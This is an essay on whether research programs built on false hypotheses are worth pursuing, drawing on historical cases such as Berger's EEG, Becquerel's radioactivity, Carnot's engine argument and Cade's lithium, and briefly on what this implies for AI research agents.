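# The value of wrong research programs, and what it implies for AI-driven science

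## What does it mean to call a wrong research program valuable?

Hans Berger, a German psychiatrist, spent much of his career looking for a physical basis for telepathy. He never found one, but in 1924 he made the first recording of human brain waves. Doctors still use his method, the electroencephalogram (EEG), to detect seizures and monitor sleep (Science News, *How Hans Berger's quest for telepathy spurred modern brain science*).

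Historians have collected a fair number of cases in which someone started from a false hypothesis and discovered something real. Occasionally the hypothesis was close to a crank theory, meaning a theory whose holders let neither criticism nor failed tests change it. It is less clear what these cases prove. Berger's success does not show that anyone should have paid for telepathy research in 1924, still less that anyone should pay for it now. The underlying question is how much effort a research community should devote to ideas that are probably wrong. Philosophers and funders have argued over this for decades, and it has lately become a practical matter for people who build AI systems that do research, including research on how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers and users intend.

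A research program is a line of work with a central hypothesis and the methods, instruments and problems that develop around it. Berger's program was wrong in that its central hypothesis was false. It was valuable for a by-product, which is a result, instrument, method or piece of mathematics that a program yields even if its central hypothesis is false.

### Believing an idea and working on it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the American philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, which largely explains how someone can recommend work on an idea they think is false without contradicting themselves. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, which requires enough evidence to justify doing so. But a scientist can pursue a theory by making it more precise, applying it to new cases, and working out and testing its consequences,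 without believing it or even thinking it more likely than its rivals.

An idea's pursuit-worthiness is how much it deserves to be worked on. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) treats this as a separate kind of appraisal with its own standards, which are usually less strict about evidence. For example, an analogy can be a respectable reason to spend a month on an idea, even though it is poor grounds for believing it. A field can also sensibly work on two theories that cannot both be true.

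Nyrup, whose doctoral thesis traces the history of the distinction, explains that Laudan wanted to answer the charge that science is irrational because scientists take up theories with less evidence than their competitors, sometimes several incompatible ones at once. The charge fails if scientists are only pursuing these theories, not accepting them. Laudan also proposed that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems in total and pursue the one that is currently solving new problems at the highest rate. In *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, von Eckardt (1990) criticised the rule for pursuit, using the young field of cognitive science as the main case. The rule gives no guidance on long-neglected ideas, because an idea that nobody has worked on has no rate of progress.

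Whether a theory is true doesn't settle whether it is worth pursuing. Physicists study the Ising model of magnetism, and social scientists study Schelling's model of segregation, knowing that both models grossly distort what they describe. Conversely, a thoroughly established theory can leave little research to do, a point that Nyrup credits to a 1976 work by the philosopher Ernan McMullin. Theories that fit the evidence equally well may also differ in their prospects. Lorentz's and Einstein's theories at first explained the known data about equally well, as Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* notes, but Einstein's led to the equivalence of mass and energy.

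The probability that an idea is true still counts towards its pursuit-worthiness, but as one factor among several. Duerr and Fischer draw here on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who complained that hypotheses arrive in a flood while testing each one takes a great deal of time, energy and money. On this view, a researcher weighs the resources a project needs against the knowledge it can be expected to bring, which depends on how valuable the possible outcomes are and how likely the project is to reach them. An improbable hypothesis can be worth pursuing if the possible gain in knowledge is large or the test needs few resources. Some projects are worthwhile whether the hypothesis turns out to be true or false. Physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or excluded it, and they call arguments of this kind "no-lose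 theorems".

Duerr and Fischer propose to count an idea's benefits as the theoretical virtues it can reasonably be expected to show, such as empirical adequacy, explanatory power and coherence. This leaves out Berger's recording instrument, which is not a virtue of a theory. If by-products are most of what false programs have to offer, counting only these virtues will undervalue those programs. However, it is not obvious that anyone can forecast by-products well enough to count them beforehand.

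### When to give up on a program

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, supplied the best-known vocabulary for how scientists hold on to a program that is in trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, every program has a hard core of central theses that its members refuse to give up. Around the core is a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, about instruments, background conditions and nearby objects, which connect the core to things that people can observe. For example, an astronomer using Newton's three laws of motion and law of gravitation also needs assumptions about the planets' positions and masses to predict what will appear in the night sky.

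So a failed prediction shows only that something in the core or the belt is false. Members of the program leave the core alone and change the belt. If a planet strays from the orbit that Newtonian mechanics predicts, Newtonians keep the law of gravitation and look for an unseen body pulling on the planet.

On its own, this would justify any amount of stubbornness, so Lakatos judged the whole sequence of theories that a program produces over time. A program is progressive if each new version predicts facts that nobody expected and some of those predictions come true. Einstein's program predicted that two stars would appear a different distance apart during an eclipse than at night, which no one had thought to measure. A program is degenerating if it stops predicting anything new, or if its new predictions keep failing and its members explain the failures afterwards. Lakatos's standard example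 was Marxism, which had predicted that the working class would sink into absolute poverty and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised country.

None of this requires the hard core to be true. Lakatos thought that all theories are "born refuted", and he defended Niels Bohr for persisting with a model of the atom whose basic assumptions contradicted one another. Nyrup reads Lakatos as mostly offering a theory of pursuit, an account of which theories are worth working on, without presenting it as one. In Lakatos's two main senses of the word, to "accept" a theory is to certify that it is worth testing and developing. Scientists can do that even after the theory has made false predictions. To "reject" a program is to stop working on it. A wrong program can therefore be good by Lakatos's standard if it keeps making new predictions that turn out to be correct.

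Lakatos's standard is less useful as advice to a funder. He accepted that degenerating programs sometimes recover, so showing that a program is degenerating is never enough to show that it should stop. The standard also gives no credit for by-products. Berger conceded late in life that brain waves could not travel far enough to carry thoughts between people. Lakatos would have had good grounds to call Berger's telepathy program degenerating, but the EEG that came out of it would have been just as useful.

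### Right against the experts, or wrong and useful

Defenders of unpopular research often conflate two kinds of story. Both begin with a heterodox hypothesis, meaning one that most experts in the field reject or ignore, whether or not it is true. The stories differ in how the hypothesis turns out.

Some heterodox ideas turn out to be right. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents move. Geologists ridiculed the idea, and hardly anyone published on it between 1930 and 1960. They accepted it only in about 1967, once they had evidence that the sea floor spreads (Gradowski, 2024, *Fringe Theories*). In 1982, when doctors blamed stress and lifestyle for stomach ulcers, the Australians Barry Marshall and Robin Warren traced most of them to a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. They won the 2005 Nobel Prize in medicine for this finding (Nobel Assembly, 2005). A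 member of the Nobel Assembly told reporters that it had gone "very much against prevailing knowledge and dogma" (Butler Eagle, *2 Australians receive Nobel*).

Berger was heterodox and wrong, and so was the physicist Nick Herbert. In 1981 Herbert designed a telegraph meant to send signals faster than light. The design contained a subtle mistake, and in finding it other physicists discovered that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Quantum encryption now relies on this fact.

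The two kinds are not always easy to separate. Scientific American's *The Right Way to Get It Wrong*, which tells Herbert's story, also lists Wegener among its "productive mistakes", because he wrongly thought that centrifugal forces moved the continents. Wegener knew that these forces were too weak, and wrote in 1929 that "the Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared" (NASA Earth Observatory, *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*). Fano and Macchia's *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties* also describes modern plate tectonics as quite different from his original theory. Still, geologists honour Wegener for being right that continents move, whereas nobody honours Berger for his ideas about telepathy.

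If a funding committee knew for certain that a hypothesis was false, it would lose most of its reason to fund a proposal like Wegener's, because the case for funding it was that the experts might be mistaken. The committee would still have some reason to fund a proposal like Berger's, because the search might produce an instrument, a body of data or a theorem even if the experts were right to dismiss the hypothesis, as they were with telepathy.

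Gradowski's argument is about cases like Wegener's, in which scientists first derided a theory and later adopted it. She concludes that intolerance of fringe theories harms science by delaying it. One of her examples is the magnetic sense of birds. A naturalist proposed it in 1859, and a famous biologist dismissed it as absurd twenty years later. It gained experimental support only in 1966, when two researchers turned the magnetic field around caged robins and the robins changed direction. This is a fair argument that experts are fallible, but we can't work out from a list of successful theories how often experts were right to dismiss an idea. The argument supports tolerating dissent but gives no reason to expect anything useful from a hypothesis that is false, so the case for wrong programs has to rest on examples like Berger's and Herbert's.

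Unlike the imaginary committee, a committee reviewing a real proposal can't be certain whether the idea is wrong. Both reasons may apply at once, because the heresy has a small chance of being true and some chance of yielding by-products if it isn't. Each reason needs separate evidence. The ulcer story, in which the heresy was true, is not evidence that wrong programs yield by-products.

### Three claims of different strength

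Even if we set aside the Wegener cases, the claim that wrong programs can be valuable has at least three meanings, which need very different amounts of evidence.

The weakest is historical: a false program once produced something good. Berger's recordings establish this by themselves.

A stronger, counterfactual claim is that the false program produced something that other work would not have produced, or not for a long time. To support it, a historian has to look at what other researchers were doing. According to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *The Hidden Beginnings of EEG Research* (2026), the English physician Richard Caton had measured electrical currents in the brains of rabbits and monkeys as early as 1875, and at least two other physiologists had made recordings from animals before Berger succeeded with people. Someone with no interest in telepathy might have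 recorded the human EEG a few years after Berger did. In that case, the telepathy hypothesis brought the discovery forward by a few years, which is a real contribution but a much smaller one than creating a whole branch of neuroscience.

The strongest claim is the policy claim that funding such programs is worthwhile on average. A single success, however dramatic, can't establish this, because the average includes the failures, which are rarely commemorated. The claim also requires a comparison with what the same people and money would have produced elsewhere, and a way of choosing programs in advance, when nobody knows which will turn out like Berger's. The policy claim can hold even if most of the programs fail. Long shots are unlikely to succeed but very valuable if they do, so a funder can lose on nearly all of them and still come out ahead overall.

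An anecdote about Berger proves the historical claim, but anyone dividing a budget needs to know whether the policy claim is true. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating the two.

### Portfolios and machine labor

The policy claim is about how well a research portfolio does as a whole, where a portfolio is the set of projects that a person, funder, field or AI system pursues at one time. Every portfolio is some mix of exploitation, which is work on options already known to be productive, and exploration, which is trying options of unknown value. Ulcer research before Marshall and Warren was mostly exploitation. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* describes gastroenterologists and surgeons arguing about which drugs and operations best reduced acid secretion, a sensible way to improve treatment if acid causes ulcers. Looking for bacteria in the stomach was exploration.

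In most human fields, no one person decides how to divide effort among competing research programs. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, thought that disagreement among scientists did much to spread that effort out. In Nyrup's account of the argument, if all scientists judged theories by identical criteria, a low bar would lead them to move from one attractive new theory to the next before anyone had time to defend the old one, while a high bar would stop anyone from trying anything new. Because scientists weigh the same considerations differently, some stay with the old theory and others leave, so the field spreads its risk without anyone having planned it.

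AI research agents change this arrangement. An AI research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can propose ideas, run experiments and write up results. Its labor is cheap compared with a scientist's. Berger spent decades on his hypothesis, and Herbert struggled to make ends meet and spent time on public assistance. When an agent fails, the main loss is the money spent on computing. It may well be worth having an agent spend an afternoon on an idea that never justified a year of a scientist's career.

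Cheaper labor does not imply that long shots should get a larger share of the work. Duerr and Fischer distinguish between whether an idea is worth pursuing at all and whether it is worth pursuing in preference to another. Cheaper labor makes more ideas worth pursuing at all, but it also makes conventional projects cheaper, so the ranking between the two may stay much the same. It hardly reduces the need for clinical trials, laboratory time or people to check results. Ten thousand agents working on false hypotheses could produce a great many plausible papers, and someone would have to search them for useful by-products.

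A thousand scientists with different training and temperaments tend to choose different projects, but a thousand copies of one AI model might all choose the same one. If they do, the unplanned hedging that Kuhn described disappears, and the people who configure the agents have to decide how much effort to devote to ideas that are probably wrong.

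## How have false hypotheses led to real discoveries?

Berger's search for traces of the mind and Herbert's faster-than-light telegraph both led to real discoveries, but in different ways. Berger's belief kept him recording from brains for more than twenty years, while Herbert's proposal gave other physicists a flaw to find. To judge whether wrong ideas are useful, we need to know what the wrong part contributed, which in some famous cases was surprisingly little. The five cases below each took a different route from error to discovery.

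### A false belief pays for an instrument

The popular story of the EEG starts in 1893, when Berger, aged 19 and doing military service, fell from his horse and nearly went under an artillery cart. The same day his sister, many miles away, became so worried about him that their father sent a telegram to ask if he was well. Berger took this for telepathy. Science News and the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics both present the rest of his career as an attempt to explain it.

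*Brainwaves*, Cornelius Borck's history of the EEG, draws on Berger's laboratory journals and confirms the accident, the telegram and Berger's belief in telepathy. But telepathy played almost no part in his research, and as far as Borck can tell, Berger wrote about it only in 1940, in his last publication. He wrote constantly about "psychic energy", which he called the purpose of his life. His interest in it came partly from the accident and partly from the Danish psychologist Alfred Lehmann. According to *The alpha rhythm*, a review of research on brain waves, Lehmann conjectured that the brain converts chemical energy into heat, electricity and psychic energy.

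Psychic energy does not exist, but the idea gave Berger something to measure. Since energy is conserved, if he could work out how much the brain used during mental effort and subtract everything that came out in physical form, the remainder would, on this theory, be the energy of thought. The belief was not especially eccentric around 1900. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald lectured on a version of it in Leipzig.

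Berger first studied blood circulation in the brain by recording changes in the brain's volume through gaps in patients' skulls. He then measured its temperature with a long, thin thermometer that he could read to a hundredth of a degree. He inserted it into the brains of patients who needed a brain puncture for medical reasons, and took readings while they did sums or someone fired a revolver nearby. The brain did warm up, but the measurements combined any psychic energy with the ordinary work of nerve cells, and Berger admitted in his 1910 book that he could not separate the two.

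Berger then turned to the remaining possibility, electricity. Late in 1910 he and a physiologist, Hans Stübel, connected a string galvanometer, which shows tiny currents as movements of a fine thread, to the brains of dogs. The thread trembled constantly, but it never made the large jump Berger expected when he touched a paw, shone a light in an eye or made a loud noise. He abandoned the project after the tenth trial. Borck is certain that Berger was already seeing rhythmic brain currents. Berger dismissed them because they did not behave as he thought psychic energy should, and he did not return to them for fourteen years.

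Berger returned to the search for brain currents through a more ordinary project. In 1924 he was applying weak currents to the brains of patients with skull defects and recording how their muscles responded. To look for currents coming out of the brain, he only had to swap the plugs. On 6 July 1924 he called in a patient he had long trusted and set him problems to solve. He noted "doubtful cortex currents" and complained that his galvanometer was too weak. According to Science News, he used a vacuum-tube amplifier that day, but according to Borck he had no such amplifier until 1931. Siemens had quoted him 20,000 marks for one in 1927, but he could not afford it. Meanwhile he spent 3,000 marks on a larger string galvanometer, then bought a more sensitive model from Siemens. The Carl Zeiss Foundation in Jena paid for several of his instruments.

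Between the first recording and the first paper, in 1929, Berger made more than a thousand traces in almost 200 experiments. He spent much of that time doubting them, because the waves might have come from the heart, the skin or vibrations in the building. To check, he recorded the heartbeat alongside the brain and even put electrodes on a shinbone. He made real progress in the autumn of 1927, when he started describing the curves before deciding whether they were any good. Two rhythms stood out in the recordings of his 15-year-old son Klaus. Berger later named the large waves, at about 11 per second, alpha waves and the smaller ones, at roughly 30 to 50 per second, beta waves.

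Contrary to Berger's expectation, the alpha waves shrank when people thought hard and grew when they lay still with their eyes closed. He kept his hypothesis for years by adding a theory that one part of the brain inhibited the rest. In 1937 he linked thought to the beta waves instead, partly because of fast traces that, Borck reports, were electrical interference.

Berger's false belief was a poor guide to the results, but it gave him a reason to make the measurement. Neurophysiologists in the 1920s were learning to record from single nerve fibres, and they thought it absurd to put two electrodes on the outside of a head and record billions of cells at once. Berger was looking for a total, so a crude measurement of the whole brain made sense to him. The belief also kept him buying better equipment after every disappointment. Belief in telepathy might have had the same effect, but Borck's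 evidence suggests that psychic energy was the idea that filled the journals.

### A false hypothesis prompts a test

On 20 January 1896 the mathematician Henri Poincaré gave a talk at the French Academy of Sciences about X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen had discovered weeks earlier. X-rays came from a vacuum tube whose glass glowed while it was running. Poincaré suggested that the glow might be producing the rays, in which case other glowing materials might emit them too. According to *The discovery of radioactivity* (Radvanyi and Villain, 2017), Henri Becquerel, a specialist in materials that glow after absorbing light, heard the talk and went back to his laboratory to test the idea.

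Poincaré's guess was wrong, because X-rays and this kind of glow, called phosphorescence, have different causes. But Becquerel's first test supported it. He wrapped a photographic plate in two sheets of thick black paper, laid crystals of a phosphorescent uranium salt on top, and left the package in the sun for several hours. When he developed the plate, it showed the outline of the crystals. A coin placed under the crystals also left an image. A thin sheet of glass, which would have blocked any chemical vapour, made no difference. On 24 February, Becquerel told the Academy in *On the rays emitted by phosphorescence* that the phosphorescent substance gave off rays that passed through opaque paper.

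This was true, but every crystal in the experiment had been in sunlight, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the light from that of the uranium.

Bad weather gave Becquerel the missing comparison. He prepared more plates on 26 and 27 February, but the sun hardly came out, so he put everything away in a drawer with the crystals still in place. On 1 March he developed the plates anyway, expecting faint images, and found very strong ones. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, an annotated edition of his notes, points out that this proved less than people often suppose, because the package had caught some daylight through the clouds and the crystals had sat on the plates for much longer than usual. But Becquerel saw what the plates might mean and ran a proper test. He set up new plates in a darkroom, shut them in boxes inside a drawer, and developed them after five hours. The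 outlines appeared again, and he reported this to the Academy the next day.

Becquerel was slower to give up the hypothesis that phosphorescence caused the radiation. The salt's visible glow faded in less than a hundredth of a second, so it could not have marked the plates, but he suggested that the salt might also have an invisible phosphorescence that lasted far longer. Radvanyi and Villain trace how his view gradually changed in the notes he published that year. In March he found that a strongly phosphorescent form of zinc sulfide had no effect on his plates, and the word "phosphorescent" soon disappeared from his titles. In May he found that uranium metal radiated more strongly than its salts, yet he still compared the effect to phosphorescence. By November, uranium that he had kept in the dark since early March was still radiating, and he conceded that nobody could yet understand where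 the energy came from.

Becquerel also reported effects that did not exist. *Becquerel's experimental mistakes* (2021) describes how he reported that the rays reflected, refracted and polarised like light, and that sunlight made them stronger. These results fitted Poincaré's idea, and later researchers had to correct them. *Hypothesis and experimental interpretation*, a study of the same episode, finds that Becquerel and the English physicist Silvanus Thompson both believed that their discovery, which we now call radioactivity, was "hyperphosphorescence", a new way for things to glow.

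The hypothesis helped by narrowing the search. It led Becquerel to test phosphorescent minerals, one of which happened to contain uranium. It also suggested the right detector, since a wrapped photographic plate was an obvious way to look for X-rays. But uranium and a photographic surface were not enough for the discovery. Le Moyne College notes that Claude Niepce de Saint-Victor had described the action of a uranium compound on photosensitive paper to the same Academy in 1858, nearly forty years before Becquerel's work.

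### A false theory contains a sound argument

Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, wanted to know the maximum work an engine could get out of heat. In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), he treated heat as most physicists then did, as a fluid called caloric that can't be created or destroyed. On this view, caloric drives a steam engine by falling from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, much as falling water drives a mill wheel, and none of it is used up. In reality, some of the heat turns into work, so less reaches the condenser than left the boiler.

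Carnot imagined an ideal engine made of gas in a cylinder. The gas expands while touching a hot body and takes in heat, then expands further without touching either body and cools. The piston then compresses the gas while it touches a cold body and gives up heat. Finally, the piston compresses the gas without contact with either body until it returns to its original state. Every step can run in reverse, so the engine can also use work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one.

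Suppose someone invents a better engine. For every 100 units of heat taken from the hot body, Carnot's engine yields 40 units of work and the new one yields 50. The new engine runs forwards and uses 40 of its 50 units to drive Carnot's engine backwards. If caloric is conserved, the new engine drops 100 units of heat to the cold body and Carnot's engine lifts the same 100 back up. Both bodies end as they began, with 10 units of work left over. That is perpetual motion, which Carnot took to be impossible. So no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures, whether it runs on steam, air or anything else.

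The argument needs caloric in only one place, which is the claim that both bodies end as they began. Here is the same arrangement with heat turning into work:

| | Hot body | Cold body | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| New engine, forwards | loses 100 | gains 50 | yields 50 |
| Carnot's engine, backwards | gains 100 | loses 60 | uses 40 |
| Both together | no change | loses 10 | yields 10 |

The 10 units of work now come from the cold body, so the energy balances. A ban on ordinary perpetual motion, which produces work from nothing, therefore cannot rule out the better engine, and the proof fails.

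Rudolf Clausius in 1850 and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, in 1851 repaired it by adding a new principle, a form of the second law of thermodynamics. In Thomson's version, no engine can draw heat from a single body and turn it into work with no other effect. The pair of engines in the table would do that, so the better engine is impossible. Clausius and Thomson kept the cycle, the idea of running it backwards and the trick of coupling two engines unchanged.

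With the repair came a formula that Carnot did not have. If an engine takes in heat Q and yields work W, then

W/Q ≤ 1 − T_cold/T_hot,

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine working between 500 and 300 kelvin can convert at most 40 per cent of its heat.

Carnot's version was accurate enough to produce new results. When the two temperatures are very close, almost none of the heat turns into work, so assuming that none of it does causes almost no error. In 1849 Thomson's brother James used Carnot's argument, including caloric, to predict that pressure lowers the freezing point of water. He reasoned that water expands as it freezes and can push a weight, so an engine that froze and melted water at one fixed temperature would produce work from nothing, which is impossible. The freezing point therefore has to shift under pressure. William confirmed the shift experimentally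 the following year.

Caloric theory helped Carnot mainly by giving him a picture of heat falling from hot to cold like water in a waterfall. This picture drew his attention to the difference in temperature, when an engineer might have looked only at the amount of heat. He seems to have outgrown it, since in private notes that his family published in 1878, long after his death, he was moving towards the view that heat is a form of motion.

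### A false theory creates a need for mathematics

In 1867 William Thomson proposed that atoms are rings of whirling ether, the invisible fluid that physicists then supposed to fill all space. Hermann von Helmholtz had shown in 1858 that in a fluid without friction, nothing could cut such a ring or bring it to rest, so it would last for ever. Thomson's friend Peter Guthrie Tait had demonstrated similar behaviour in Edinburgh with smoke rings, which bounced off each other like rubber. In *On Vortex Atoms*, Thomson argued that the durability of ether rings would explain why atoms are permanent. A ring could also be knotted, and the knot could never come undone, so each chemical element might be a different knot.

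If elements were knots, chemists would need a list of knots, and nobody had one. Johann Listing, a German mathematician, had studied a few in the 1840s, and Tait began a systematic table in 1876. He drew each knot as a closed curve that crosses over and under itself, worked out the possible patterns for a given number of crossings, and then tried to remove duplicate drawings of the same knot. This last step was hard because he had no general way of proving that two knots were different, so he had to compare them patiently by eye.

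By 1877 Tait had listed the knots with up to seven crossings. There are fourteen, not counting the unknotted ring, mirror images, or knots made by tying two simpler ones in a row. Thomas Kirkman, an English clergyman, and Charles Little, an American professor, then joined the work. By 1885 they had reached ten crossings for the large class of knots in which the string goes alternately over and under.

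Thomson lost faith in vortex atoms by about 1890, and physicists later gave up the ether as well. Tait's knot table outlasted the theory because whether two knots are the same does not depend on what atoms are made of. Tait had also adopted some working rules that he could not prove. One was that an alternating drawing of a knot has as few crossings as possible if none of them is obviously removable. Mathematicians proved this rule in 1987, using a knot polynomial that Vaughan Jones had discovered in 1984.

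The vortex theory of atoms gave Tait a reason to spend years on the dull, difficult work of counting knots. Carnot used caloric theory in his reasoning about heat engines, but Tait did not use the vortex theory to do the counting.

### A wrong reason leads to the right drug

John Cade, a psychiatrist at a veterans' hospital outside Melbourne, suspected that mania was a kind of poisoning. He thought the body might be making too much of some normal substance, as it does when the thyroid is overactive. He looked for the poison by injecting patients' urine into guinea pigs. Urine from manic patients seemed to kill them in smaller doses than urine from other people.

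Cade identified urea as the ingredient that killed the animals, but manic patients did not have enough extra urea to explain the difference. He guessed that uric acid was making the urea more toxic. Uric acid barely dissolves in water, so he tested the idea with its most soluble salt, lithium urate. He expected the mixture to be more toxic than urea alone, but it was less toxic.

Cade then tried lithium carbonate, which contains no uric acid. After about two hours the guinea pigs became so placid that they hardly reacted when he turned them on their backs. He later gave lithium to ten patients with mania and reported in *Lithium Salts in the Treatment of Psychotic Excitement* (*Medical Journal of Australia*, 1949) that all ten improved. One man who had been ill for five years went home and returned to his old job, but he relapsed when he stopped taking the drug. Lithium did little for three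 patients with depression.

Almost every step in Cade's reasoning was weak. Later research did not support the idea of a poison in the urine, and the guinea pigs may have been calm only because the dose was making them ill. His hypothesis gave no reason to expect lithium to have any effect, whereas Becquerel's at least predicted that his crystals would affect the plate. Cade used lithium because it made uric acid dissolve. He treated mania and was watching for changes in behaviour, and the hypothesis contributed only by bringing lithium into his experiments.

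Lithium was also dangerous, since the useful dose is close to the toxic one. Cade's first patient died of lithium poisoning in 1950. Doctors could not work out how much to give from a wrong theory of why the drug worked, so they had to learn it by measuring the lithium in patients' blood.

### What the cases share

All five men did work whose outcome their beliefs could not determine. Berger's beliefs could not make the alpha waves grow during arithmetic, and Cade's could not make the mixture deadlier. Berger, Cade and Becquerel all took direct measurements. Carnot's argument was tested less directly, by others who checked it against freezing water. Tait measured nothing, but an entry in his table could be wrong, and a few of the entries his successors added were.

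Someone also had to notice the unexpected result, and this happened less reliably than the legends suggest. Berger missed his own discovery in 1910. In March 1896, Becquerel reported no effect from zinc sulfide. On the same day, Louis Troost, another member of the Academy, announced that it worked so well that it could replace X-ray tubes, but nobody could reproduce his result. Even Edgar Adrian, the Cambridge physiologist who won a Nobel Prize in 1932 for his work on nerves, was slow to follow up an unexpected result. In the late 1920s he and Rachel Matthews saw regular slow waves in recordings from an eel's eye, but they set the problem aside because the waves did not fit what they were looking for.

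It helped to have a definite expectation. Becquerel expected faint images, so strong ones surprised him. Had he held a vaguer belief that fit either result, he would have learned nothing. The physicist Max Delbrück is another example. Scientific American says he turned to viruses that infect bacteria because he thought they were close to bare genes, made of protein. He and Salvador Luria infected the same bacteria with two strains, hoping to catch the slower one half-copied. Instead, one strain kept the other out. While trying to understand why some bacteria resisted infection, they devised a test that showed that bacteria evolve through random mutations. Delbrück was not entirely pleased with the result, and in a 1946 lecture he complained that research on bacteria was threatening to crowd out his work on viruses.

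Finally, other people could check Berger's results without sharing his beliefs. The Max Planck Institute says that Adrian and Bryan Matthews repeated his experiment in order to refute it. Borck says instead that they had already found similar rhythms in goldfish and water beetles and wanted to compare them with Berger's. In 1934 they recorded from each other's heads and found the alpha rhythm almost at once in Adrian, though not in Matthews. Adrian, who did not share Berger's belief in psychic energy, printed his own brain waves next to those of a beetle.

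Marie and Pierre Curie did not need Poincaré's hypothesis either. They replaced Becquerel's photographic plates with an electrical instrument that measured how strongly a sample radiated. Marie Curie found that thorium was active too, and that some uranium ores were more active than uranium itself. This led the couple to discover two new elements, polonium and radium, in 1898. Similarly, Mogens Schou and colleagues in Denmark did not rely on the uric acid hypothesis when they tested lithium against a placebo, in a trial published in 1954.

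The physicist Asher Peres, who reviewed Herbert's paper on the telegraph for a journal, was sure that it was wrong but could not find the mistake. He recommended publishing it, arguing that an error so hard to find would lead to further advances.

Psychic energy never became something other laboratories could work with. Berger published estimates of its upper limit in 1910 and 1919. The Viennese physiologist Arnold Durig reviewed the first estimate and suspected that the temperature changes it was based on were chance variation.

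## Do the famous cases justify backing more wrong ideas?

Writers who like Berger's story often use it to recommend backing similar research. In *Why science needs the strange*, the psychologist Richard Wiseman describes how Berger's belief in telepathy led to the EEG, adds a story about Solomon Asch, and suggests encouraging researchers to study things that seem anomalous or downright weird. As a boy, Asch watched a wine glass at a religious ceremony and was sure he saw the level drop, because adults had told him that spirits would drink from it. He later ran famous experiments on how people give in to a group. Those experiments did not depend on spirits, so his story is not really an example of a false hypothesis that proved useful. Even many perfect examples would be weak evidence that the next such project deserves funding.

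### Nobody has counted the failures

Suppose historians know of 20 false programs that led to something important. If scientists have seriously pursued 200 false programs in all, the success rate is one in ten. If they have pursued 20,000, it is one in a thousand. The anecdotes would be the same either way, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Gradowski, who wants scientists to be much more welcoming to fringe theories, accepts that the vast majority seem to fail. She does not think anyone can realistically weigh the risks against the benefits for fringe theories in general at present.

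A fair count would start from a list of heterodox programs drawn up before their outcomes were known, with a rule for which programs to include. Gradowski suggests measuring how fringe a theory is partly by how rarely it appears in its field's journals, which could be done without knowing whether the theory was true. Someone would then have to follow every program on the list for several decades and record its by-products as well as whether its central hypothesis held up.

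The count would also need a list of conventional projects that cost about the same, because conventional research has by-products too. Röntgen found X-rays during ordinary experiments with vacuum tubes.

No such study seems to exist. A historian could start with the many fringe theories debunked in Martin Gardner's 1957 book *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science* and ask what each one left behind. But Gardner chose theories he found ridiculous, so the result would probably understate the value of wrong theories.

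Some gaps in the record may make wrong ideas look less useful than they were. A failed program may have left behind a calibration method or a table of measurements that later researchers used without remembering where it came from. Gradowski adds that a theory's failure is unsurprising when hardly any experts are willing to work on it. Even a complete count would therefore measure how fringe theories do when most scientists shun them, and they might do better with more help.

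### How much sooner did the discoveries come?

Suppose a discovery is worth *b* a year and would have come *d* years later without the error that led to it. The error then contributed roughly *b* × *d*. If someone else would have recorded the human EEG in 1939, Berger's belief in psychic energy contributed about ten years of the EEG's value.

Caton, who recorded from animal brains in 1875, had no such belief. He wanted to find out which parts of the brain handle which senses, and the British Medical Association gave him a grant to do so (Coenen, *The Erratic History of Electroencephalography*, 2024). Two years later he reported that he could also detect a weaker current from the scalp (Stone and Hughes, *Early History of Electroencephalography and Establishment of the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society*, 2013). In 1890 Adolf Beck, a physiologist in Kraków who did not know of Caton's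 work, found the same waves in animals. He also saw them fade when he stimulated the animal, much as Berger's alpha waves later faded when his subjects concentrated. Beck's paper started a dispute over priority, in which a Viennese professor cited a sealed letter he had deposited seven years earlier. Caton settled it by pointing to his own abstract of 1875.

So physiologists repeatedly found brain waves in animals without a false theory of the mind. Berger's contribution was to record them in people, and by the early 1930s others were close to doing the same. Jan Tönnies, an engineer at a well-funded institute in the Berlin suburb of Buch, built an ink-writing brain recorder in 1932. By early 1934 he and a colleague were recording from the exposed brains of surgical patients. In Cambridge, Adrian and Matthews had a good amplifier and had already seen similar rhythms in beetles. On this evidence,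 someone would probably have recorded the human EEG by the late 1930s without Berger.

Without Berger, the delay could also have been longer. Nobody followed up Caton's scalp result in people for almost fifty years. In 1918 Alexander Forbes's laboratory at Harvard photographed a rhythm of ten waves a second from the brain of a cat, but Forbes attributed it to tremors from a nearby construction site. The group in Buch probably had the best recording equipment in the world, yet one of its leading members thought that recording from the whole brain at once was futile and that the alpha rhythm did not exist. Adrian learned of Berger's work in late 1933, from references in the Buch group's papers. Without that work, these researchers might have taken years to try the experiment, and the war would then have delayed them further. A total delay of five to fifteen years seems a reasonable guess.

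The English physicist Silvanus Thompson seems to have detected radioactivity independently within weeks of Becquerel. In January 1896 he was trying to shorten the long exposures that X-ray photographs needed by placing fluorescent materials against the film. In February he put heaps of several such materials on a sheet of aluminium with a photographic plate behind it, and left them on a south-facing windowsill for several days. He reported in *On Hyperphosphorescence* that the plate had darkened behind the two uranium compounds. He wrote to the physicist George Stokes, who replied, "I fear that you have already been anticipated" (quoted in Cartwright, 2024, *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split*), and referred him to Becquerel's note of 24 February.

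Thompson's result is good evidence that physics could have managed without Becquerel, but weaker evidence that it could have managed without the mistaken link between phosphorescence and penetrating rays, which influenced both men. Thompson started from a practical aim, but he ran the windowsill test after reading a French report that phosphorescent zinc sulfide seemed to make aluminium more transparent to X-rays. Becquerel opened his first note with the same report. Although they worked independently, both put their uranium in the sun and explained the result as a kind of phosphorescence.

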